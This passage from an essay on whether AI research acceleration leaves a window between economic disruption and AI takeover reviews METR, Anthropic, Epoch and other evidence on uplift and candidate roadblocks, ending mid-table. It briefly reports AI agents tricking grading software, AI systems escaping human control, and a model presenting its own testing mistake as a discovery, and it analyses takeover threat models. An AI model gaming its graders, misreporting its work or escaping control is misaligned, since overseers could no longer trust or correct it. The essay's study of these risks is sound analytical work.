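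An uplift of 2.5 speeds up progress by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs computing power. Kwa used a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power raised to the power 0.45. With the same computers, researchers who got 2.8 times as much done would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. This explains how Anthropic could say that AI had fallen well short of doubling its progress while its engineers were producing code very quickly.

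### Can researchers judge their own speed?

Anthropic also surveyed 130 people on its research teams in March, and their median answer was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff answering informal polls on the company's chat system put their average at about 12 times with the best internal model. Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four, and METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

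Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests counting a speed-up as fourfold only if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and instead have all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. Many people could say that AI made them four times as productive and still refuse that exchange, because they were thinking of the parts of the job where AI helps most.

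People have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial from the first half of 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a lot since, and METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people who benefited most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

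Surveys can also be falsely reassuring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models were not close to automating research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important criticism was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR found later in the year.

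Experiments with a clear measure of success avoid some of these problems. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

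The second result is impressive, but it did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Both experiments measure the work AI is best at. AI is still weak at picking the right question, and research as a whole speeds up less than the part AI speeds up most.

### Does faster work mean faster progress?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of talk about an imminent intelligence explosion, made a broader objection in September 2026. Some people thought an Anthropic chart of how much of its research AI was doing showed superintelligence approaching. Narayanan replied that they were confusing several different things. Handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, and automating every task is different from automating the whole process they belong to. Automating the process might not speed up progress,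 and faster progress is still a long way from recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI has since come to write nearly all the code for many teams, which release software somewhat faster but still need engineers. Narayanan says it is unclear how much their users have gained.

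He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed down. A researcher's output is easy to see, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so institutions reward publishing more rather than making progress. AI could make this worse if researchers consult the same few models and end up with the same ideas.

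Finally, Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that anyone knows how to specify, because people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. This would matter a great deal for r, because the model assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the original work at the original speed, and everything else has to wait for them. Research could then never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. He would rather governments regulate fully closed loops, in which AI builds its successor without people, than limit computing power.

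METR's assessment two months later partly answers Narayanan's objection, because it measured the progress of the models themselves, whereas lines of code and staff surveys measure activity. If METR is right, AI has gone from doing more tasks to speeding up progress in at least one company. His warning about measurement still applies, though, because METR relied heavily on benchmarks. An earlier METR note found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in a standard coding benchmark. Faster gains in benchmark scores may therefore not mean equally faster gains in usefulness.

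Counting discoveries would be a tougher test. A discovery is much closer to what people mean by progress than a benchmark score is. In an August 2026 METR note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an effect of language models in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But public records leave out what companies keep private, and AI companies have the strongest reasons to hide the discoveries that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

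### How hard must AI be pushing?

Kwa looked at METR's result and asked how much faster progress should become if researchers get more done. Cotra reasoned in the opposite direction, asking how much more they must be getting done if progress has doubled.

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the software uses that power. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so for overall progress to double in speed, software must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra put this at two to three times as fast, allowing for some doubt about METR's figures. Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not grown faster, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

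Even that may be too low, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. A fixed boost would produce a burst of progress that gradually faded, so AI has to help more and more to keep up a doubled pace for months. Cotra therefore guessed that the boost had reached about tenfold by autumn 2026, which she compared to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

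Cotra stressed that her estimate was very uncertain, but found that it lined up well with the 12-times figure that staff had reported. The match would be more convincing if the polls were better evidence. Her estimate is also about four times Kwa's, though Kwa looked only at coding agents in the spring, while Cotra looked at all help from AI in the autumn, when models were better. For both to be right, the uplift must have risen very quickly or AI must be helping a great deal with work other than coding.

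Cotra calculated that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa used a simple model to predict that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032.

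### What does a doubled pace show about r?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that METR's assessment strongly persuaded him that AI may be closer to doing all AI research than most people thought. He warned against conflating this with the question of whether progress will keep accelerating after that, on which he changed his mind only moderately.

He broke the feedback into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the greater effort produces better AI. The first step turned out to be much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in the models greatly increased the amount of work they could do. On the second step, some economists had argued that extra labour would hardly help without a matching increase in computing power. A doubled pace rules out the strongest form of that view, although a shortage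 of computers could still slow progress later. He changed his view of the last step, which r describes, only a little. Some of the recent gains came because progress had become easier, especially through reinforcement learning, which suggests that effort produces slightly more improvement than he had thought.

Calculating r requires knowing both how fast software improved and how much research effort grew, because r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that software used to double once a year and now doubles twice. If cumulative effort also doubled twice in that year, r is 1. If effort doubled only once, r is 2. If AI helped so much that effort doubled four times, r is only 0.5, and the feedback would fade once AI had to sustain it alone. For a given pace of progress, a larger boost from AI to researchers therefore implies a lower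 r. METR's measurement of the pace has wide margins of error, and estimates of the boost range from Kwa's 2.5 to the 12 in the staff polls, so r could be above or below 1.

The strength of the loop also depends on how much research a better AI can do. The calculation behind the table of doublings assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. If AI researchers became cleverer as well as more numerous, so that each doubling of software quadrupled research effort, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 0.5. If a shortage of computers meant that each doubling raised effort by only 41%, r would have to be above 2. Davidson thinks the evidence makes the first case look more likely than it did a year ago, but that it still "could go either way".

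He adds that automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even if the pace then stopped rising, and he doubts that people could cope with that. Thresholds that would be four years apart at the earlier pace would instead be 16 months to two years apart. That would leave some time between disruption and takeover, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty, and AI would be doing the research throughout.

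## What would a roadblock have to look like?

Once AI does much of its own research, it can also work on whatever is holding it back, so an obstacle that would have stopped human researchers for a decade might last only a year or two. To produce an intermediate period, an obstacle would have to meet five conditions. These are inferred from the definitions of the window and its two thresholds, not taken from an established list.

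1. It stops or greatly slows AI above the disruption threshold and below the takeover threshold.
2. It resists research by AI as well as by people.
3. Developers cannot get round it with a different method.
4. It affects every leading developer.
5. It lasts long enough for society to absorb the AI that already exists.

An obstacle could fail by stopping AI at the wrong level. If AI had stopped improving for good in 2021, it would have disrupted very little. If robots never learned to use their hands as well as people do, electricians and nurses would keep their jobs, but this would not stop an AI that could take over through hacking and persuasion. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to take over, so nobody can be sure that a particular obstacle would stop it below that level.

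### Could AI researchers remove it?

An obstacle made up of thousands of small engineering problems would not last long once AI was doing the engineering. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

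Other obstacles involve waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lacks some ability and human researchers would need ten years to supply it. If AI provides ten times as much research labour, and the work speeds up in proportion, the wait falls to one year. But if three of the ten years are experiments that nobody can hurry, only the other seven years shrink, to 0.7 of a year, and the wait is 3.7 years:

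wait = years of fixed experiments + (years of other research ÷ speed-up)

| Research labour | Wait if all the work can be hurried | Wait if three years cannot be |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 10 years | 10 years |
| Twice as much | 5 years | 6.5 years |
| Ten times as much | 1 year | 3.7 years |
| A hundred times as much | About 5 weeks | Just under 3.1 years |
| Unlimited | None | 3 years |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also applies when people remain a bottleneck in AI research. If supplying the missing ability still took five years with ten times the labour, about 4.4 of the original ten years would have to be work that cannot be sped up. The strength of a candidate roadblock therefore depends on how much of the work extra intelligence cannot speed up.

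That part may be smaller than it looks. Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it. The company now has Claude also review every proposed change. It tested this reviewer on old code and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. AI might similarly find a way to learn as much from a three-month experiment as people learn from a three-year one. On the other hand, the example assumes that ten times the labour makes research ten times as fast, when ten researchers can rarely do in one year what one researcher does in ten.

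### Could developers get round it?

In November 2024, Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might all be getting diminishing returns from training larger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "There is no wall", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* Even if the reports were right, the limit applied only to training larger models, and developers were already using another method, reinforcement learning, to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the later gains in coding and mathematics.

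The same doubt applies to newer reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded this November that scaling was reaching its limits. Even if that is right, AI could keep improving in other ways.

A roadblock can also fail by stopping only some developers. Anthropic writes that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead but achieve much less than a coordinated pause. A law in a single country has a similar weakness.

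A scientific obstacle affects every developer until one of them solves it. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance a year of finding a solution, independently of the others. Each has a 59% chance of still being stuck after five years, but the chance that all five are still stuck is only 7%. The solution might then spread quickly. In one scenario from *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a company makes a breakthrough and rivals hire away its researchers. Four months later, another company has a comparable model.

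### Would it last long enough?

A war that cut off the supply of chips for a year might stop every developer, and research would not replace the chips in time. But a year would still be too short, because by Alexander's median estimate AI would need ten years to spread through half of knowledge-work jobs.

If developers keep building data centres and improving their methods while an obstacle holds AI back, AI could advance very quickly once the obstacle is gone, ending the intermediate period abruptly. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote to help British officials test their policies, warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough later.

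Delays in the outside world, such as adoption lag, postpone disruption without slowing AI research, so they shorten the window instead of acting as a roadblock. Anthropic points out that even an AI that improved itself without human help would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and could not bring forward an election.

### Walls, slowdowns and ceilings

Obstacles that meet all five conditions could still lead to very different outcomes. A *wall* stops progress in general, a *slowdown* makes it much slower, and a *ceiling* limits one ability while the others keep improving. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) also has separate scenarios for stalled and slowed progress. The table assumes that AI has just crossed the disruption threshold and that the two thresholds are four years apart at the pace before the obstacle.

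| Obstacle | Length of the window | World it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | As long as the wall lasts, plus up to four years | People adapt to AI that has stopped changing |
| Slowdown to a quarter of the old pace | 16 years | People keep having to adapt, but have years to do it |
| Ceiling on one ability | As long as the ceiling lasts, if a takeover needs that ability | AI does most work, and people do what it cannot |

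Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio sees a "clear possibility" of a wall. He means a difficulty that nobody foresees now or solves quickly.

Anthropic included a wall among the three futures it described in June 2026:

- **Progress stalls.** Existing AI spreads through the economy but stops getting much better. The judgement of a great researcher might not come from more data and computing power, for example, or chips and electricity might run short.
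- **People direct ever more productive AI.** AI does most of the development work, while people choose the research directions and judge the results.
- **AI fully improves itself.** AI systems design their successors, and the supply of computing power sets the pace.

Only a stall involves a roadblock, because in the second future gains would still build on one another and AI could still reach the takeover threshold. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, since every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. It also thinks a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

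Life would keep changing even if AI progress stalled. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Defenders now struggle more to fix flaws than to find them, and a stall would not solve that problem.

CFG describes a roadblock in its "Plateau" scenario. Developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. The leading company then bets on one last training run, with five times as much computation as any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but by 2029 people have cheap, useful AI and have had time to get used to it. In the other ending, the training run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave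 of cyberattacks overwhelms shops and local governments.

In this scenario, the world is fairly calm if the wall lasts and chaotic if it breaks. A roadblock gives society time but need not cause years of turmoil. CFG's story begins in mid-2025 and has progress levelling off by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast.

The disruption threshold depends not only on AI's abilities but also on who can get hold of AI and how well society defends itself, as the two slowdown scenarios from the Government Office for Science show. In both, progress slows after 2028 and AI gets the lowest score for ability on a five-point scale, though it is still much more capable than today's. In "Slow Burn", firms give AI little autonomy, job losses fall mainly on junior staff, and defences generally keep up with attacks. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download models nearly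 as good as the best. Firms lay off some middle managers as well as junior staff, criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and AI systems outside human control cause service outages.

### A world with one missing ability

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), a forum post that imagines large effects from AI without superintelligence, gives the most detailed picture of a ceiling on AI's intelligence. In the scenario, developers make AI reliable and able to complete long tasks by 2027, but its general intelligence stops just below that of the smartest people. About 4% of people are still clearly smarter than the best models, but this protects very few jobs because few require that much intelligence.

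In one scenario, unemployment in the United States passes 10% in January 2028 and reaches 25% by the end of 2029. By then the economy is growing by 20% a year, about the pace of the four-year doubling Christiano predicted. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month. By 2035, most people spend their days on AI-generated entertainment, and nobody has built superintelligence or really solved alignment.

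This is an intermediate period in the full sense, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that automating AI research would not help much, because models cannot become much smarter without far more computation. The second is that AI just below the level of the cleverest people could not take over, even with vast numbers of copies. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call the limit on intelligence in the first assumption plausible but far from certain. A commenter on the post also expected today's language models to level off, but thought someone might build superintelligence by an unrelated method, anywhere from one to a hundred years from now.

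Some of the story already looks doubtful. In it, AI still can't significantly automate AI research in the spring of 2027, but METR thought AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. AI's recent mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against the story, because the story is compatible with AI outperforming everyone at tasks whose answers a computer can check.

CFG describes a milder ceiling in "Big AI", where AI agents make research 50% faster but cannot come up with promising hypotheses and still need human supervision. In one ending, American economic growth is about one percentage point higher by 2028. How disruptive a ceiling is depends on which ability is missing and how much work can go on without it.

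### How would people know that AI had reached a roadblock?

Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman listed signs of rapid progress towards AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. His post, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, includes the following:

- Reasoning improves on problems without clear right answers, as well as in mathematics and coding.
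- AI agents work for hours, and eventually months, in open settings such as the internet.
- AI becomes harder to trick.
- Organisations beyond the early adopters begin to use it.
- Larger models still bring broad improvements.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- Researchers make about one major breakthrough a year.

Newman would treat slow, unreliable progress on several of these as strong evidence that such AI was not close. A shortfall in only one or two would be weaker evidence, since AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for it. Slow adoption would count only if it also held back AI development. He considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign, but doubted that outsiders could see it. Even in his slow scenario, people looking for breakthroughs work twice as fast with AI, so faster work inside AI companies does not rule out a roadblock.

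Company data would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. They argue that no single measure is enough. One of the most useful here is compute efficiency, which tracks how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance.

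Comparing effort with results would help to identify the obstacle. If companies put more AI labour into research but efficiency and most abilities stopped improving, that would suggest a wall. If one group of abilities stayed flat while the rest improved, that would suggest a ceiling. If spending fell before progress slowed, the cause might be a lack of money, and progress could resume when investors returned. Rising effort alone would show little because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, developers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

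Companies have begun to publish some of this information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on researchers' time, the use of AI agents, the number of experiments and the company's score on a general index of AI ability. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

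*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work inside companies, and compares it with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is good evidence that AI is worse at messy work than at tests. But OpenAI's figure was still growing, and four months of data are too few to show that the growth will stop.

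Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks but was weaker where it had to use judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its researchers found none of the designs useful. This could be an early sign of a ceiling on judgement, or judgement could be developing a year or two behind other abilities. METR would have to repeat the tests with several generations of models to tell which.

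### Why would a few quiet months not be enough?

AI companies release models at intervals. If AI's abilities doubled every four months and a company released a model every eight months, the public would see no change for eight months and then a fourfold improvement. Tests also run out of hard questions, so scores can level off near the maximum while the models keep getting better.

Estimates of the pace can change a lot with a little new data. In 2026, two forecasters at AI Futures estimated that the length of task AI could complete doubled every 5.5 months, then changed their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months after METR revised its measurements and tested a few more models. Reports of a plateau have also been premature before. After such reports in late 2024, the newsletter *Tech Trends 2026 update* reported early signs that language models were levelling off. But in November 2026, Kinniment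 and colleagues found rapid improvement in the abilities most relevant to AI research.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a quiet spell should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has just reached a roadblock. A roadblock would always produce a quiet six months, but suppose that 30% of six-month periods are quiet anyway. After one quiet period, the chance of a roadblock rises to

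0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%

Four quiet periods in a row would raise it to about 93% if they were independent. They probably would not be, since a single cause, such as a fall in investment, could produce all four.

Two years without visible progress could make it very likely that a roadblock exists, but people still could not easily tell whether it would last less than two more years or several decades. In the earlier example, AI needed 3.7 years to supply the missing ability, even with ten times the research labour.

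## Is there an unsolved technical problem that could be the roadblock?

AI still does some things badly, and a lasting weakness could in principle keep it between the disruption and takeover thresholds. Sceptics usually point to research judgement, retaining what it learns from experience, work whose results no computer can check, or physical skill. A weakness would be a roadblock only if it met the five conditions: it stops AI between the thresholds, research by AI can't solve it, developers can't work around it, it affects all of them, and it lasts long enough for society to adjust.

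### Can AI judge what is worth researching?

Researchers often call this ability taste. It means choosing good problems, guessing which experiments will be informative, seeing which results matter and knowing when to drop an idea. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. A company could run 10,000 agents at once, but they would be copies of similar models, so they would tend to propose similar solutions and wait for the same few people to supervise them.

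AI companies still leave these decisions to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that METR looked at how four leading labs use agents internally and found no evidence that any lab relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would have meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

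*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch on 17 November, reports results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

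A score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and her colleagues explain, models may be earning the easier points, such as suggesting a promising research direction, while missing harder ones, such as turning that direction into a workable experiment. In one pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A person would have had to spot the mistake before the rest of the work could be useful.

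Other researchers have found the same weakness in longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help and chose directions similar to the human researchers'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

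Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But repeating one project with a different company's model produced nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clearer measure of success. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published, which the models had never seen. At equal training time, Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable achieved no gain and reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Newer models also failed to match the technique, even though they had probably memorised the paper. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying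 one out.

Kanke tested whether AI models can come up with good experiments and whether they can pick the best ones. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Other AI systems ran every experiment and judged 194 of them to be sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. But the models were poor at picking the best of their own proposals. Their top choices did better than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than the experiment each model wrote down first. AI systems did all the judging, so human experts might have counted fewer good experiments.

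Poor choices of experiment hardly matter when experiments take little computing time. Each of Kanke's experiments could use one chip for at most 45 minutes, so a single chip could run all 415 in about 13 days. A company cannot do hundreds of full-size training runs that each take months, so the choice of which to try matters a great deal.

The largest test of AI researchers also found few new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing one another's work and founding a journal. The agents were often careful, and about a third of those at the first laboratory to join openly corrected their own claims before their studies came out. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less original than people's,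 and that the agents still needed human guidance.

Poor judgement is therefore a weakness of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It might also keep AI at the level that would produce an intermediate period. An AI that cannot tell when its plan has failed could still do a lot of office work, but it would struggle to outmanoeuvre a government.

AI models' lack of judgement does not stop AI progress, because people can supply the judgement. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled while its models still had this weakness. The weakness would keep people involved and limit how far research could speed up, but a roadblock would have to do much more than that.

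The weakness may not last. Kanke cites researchers who run large batches of ideas and train a model on the outcomes to predict which ideas will work. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model went from 65% to 82% in less than a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

### Does AI need to learn on the job?

A new employee may be of little use for the first few weeks and then improve for years. A language model can use what is in its current conversation or its notes, but its developers normally stop changing its internal settings when training ends, so it can work for a firm for six months without developing the feel for the job that a person would. Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*.

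Patel has been one of the best-known people to treat models' lack of basic learning abilities as a serious limit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that this lack makes models less productive. He still thinks it is naive to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Lambert doubts that AI-assisted tuning will produce new approaches such as continual learning.

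But Patel no longer expects this to delay superintelligence for long. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was probably at least most of a decade away. When he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November, Patel (2026) thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

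Both of Patel's views can be right if AI research depends less on accumulated experience than most jobs do. The lack of continual learning would then delay disruption more than takeover, because firms would be slow to replace their accountants while AI inside a laboratory kept improving. This would shorten the period of disruption before a takeover, making a sudden takeover more likely.

Recent results show that models can learn quickly within a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Mantell and Stewart report that in about six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. But neither result shows that a model would remember next month what it learned today. The *Slay the Spire* result also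 compares different models, so it partly measures what developers learned between releases.

Developers can also partly get around the lack of continual learning by training the next model on records of what thousands of copies did at work. The new model then benefits from that experience, even though no single model learns as it works. This is slower than the way a good apprentice learns, and customers may not let a developer use their private records. But it makes the lack of continual learning a doubtful roadblock, and one successful new method could remove it altogether.

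### What happens where no computer can check the answer?

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that these gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities AI would need to improve itself. A program can test whether software works, but nobody can write a similar test for whether a research question is interesting.

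Lambert argues that, in building language models, agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error rate, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. A lower error rate may not make a model more useful. He thinks AI writing has stopped improving much because people disagree about what good writing is. He expects AI research to level off too, but because there are too many things to try and the goal is too broad.

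Progress in mathematics is the strongest evidence against such a roadblock. GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems, then scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat existing ideas. Proving a conjecture that has been open since 1859 requires choosing among many possible approaches, and no computer can check in advance which will work. Training on answers that a computer can check must therefore have given models some judgement about steps that it cannot check.

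However, mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and a computer could check the finished proof. Epoch's models failed mostly at deciding what to ask and working out what the results meant, and an AI could be bad at both even if it were the best mathematician in the world.

Economics is an intermediate case, because a computer can check a paper's calculations but not whether the paper is worth extending. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied AI to the data and code behind 4,452 published articles. The AI flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and in 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. In 923 articles, about a fifth of the total, it produced a new extension that fitted the original article's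 aims. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) Producing these extensions goes well beyond checking calculations, but in every case people had already chosen the question and collected the data.

AI might also learn to do the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' reviews of their own papers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. So the AI could recognise a bad paper more easily than write a good one, and a developer could in principle use that difference to train AI to do better research. But if a model prefers its own output to better human work, as Hong found, its judgments would be poor feedback for training.

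This weakness affects every company that relies on automatic checking, and it could last because clearer feedback may take years to arrive. The main doubt is whether it would prevent a takeover. A computer can easily check whether a hacking attempt has worked, and GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. If hacking were enough for a takeover, poor judgement in other areas would not prevent one. But an AI that also had to win over allies and predict how a government would react would depend on skills for which it had little reliable training.

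In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the new Claude model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". Important gaps remain, but they are no longer due to simple errors, and he finds them harder to describe.

### Would clumsy robots hold AI back?

Physical skill is the longest-standing obstacle. In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." Computers could do things people find difficult, such as advanced calculation, before they could do things any child can do.

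Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, quoted this in a 2023 essay collecting the best arguments against AI soon transforming the economy. They thought growth was very unlikely to speed up greatly until machines could handle the physical world, because so much of housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport depends on it.

Their general argument is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit its effect. They imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings, and an AI that makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction. Suppose that each originally takes half of all the work, that people can move between the two jobs, and that everyone wants articles and buildings in the same proportions as before. The economy then grows by a factor of

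1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5) ≈ 2

If writing takes half the time a job requires, even infinitely fast writing could at most double output. Research has a similar bottleneck when a scientist has to read papers and then move fluids between test tubes, because faster reading doesn't speed up the lab work.

This is a good argument about economic growth, and it is still relevant in 2026. Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. But the argument is much weaker as a case for a roadblock, because most AI research happens on computers and clumsy robots would barely slow it. If robots stayed clumsy, people would keep their physical jobs and there would be less visible disruption, while AI's other abilities kept improving. Clumsy robots would stop a takeover only if the AI needed machines to replace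 the people who run power stations and chip factories, and could not persuade or force those people to keep working.

The table applies the five conditions to each weakness. The entries are judgements about the evidence up to December 2026.

| Weakness | Holds AI between the thresholds? | Resists research by AI? | Leaves no way round? | Affects all developers? | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
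| Research judgement | Possibly | Partly, where feedback is slow | No, people can supply it | Probably | Doubtful |
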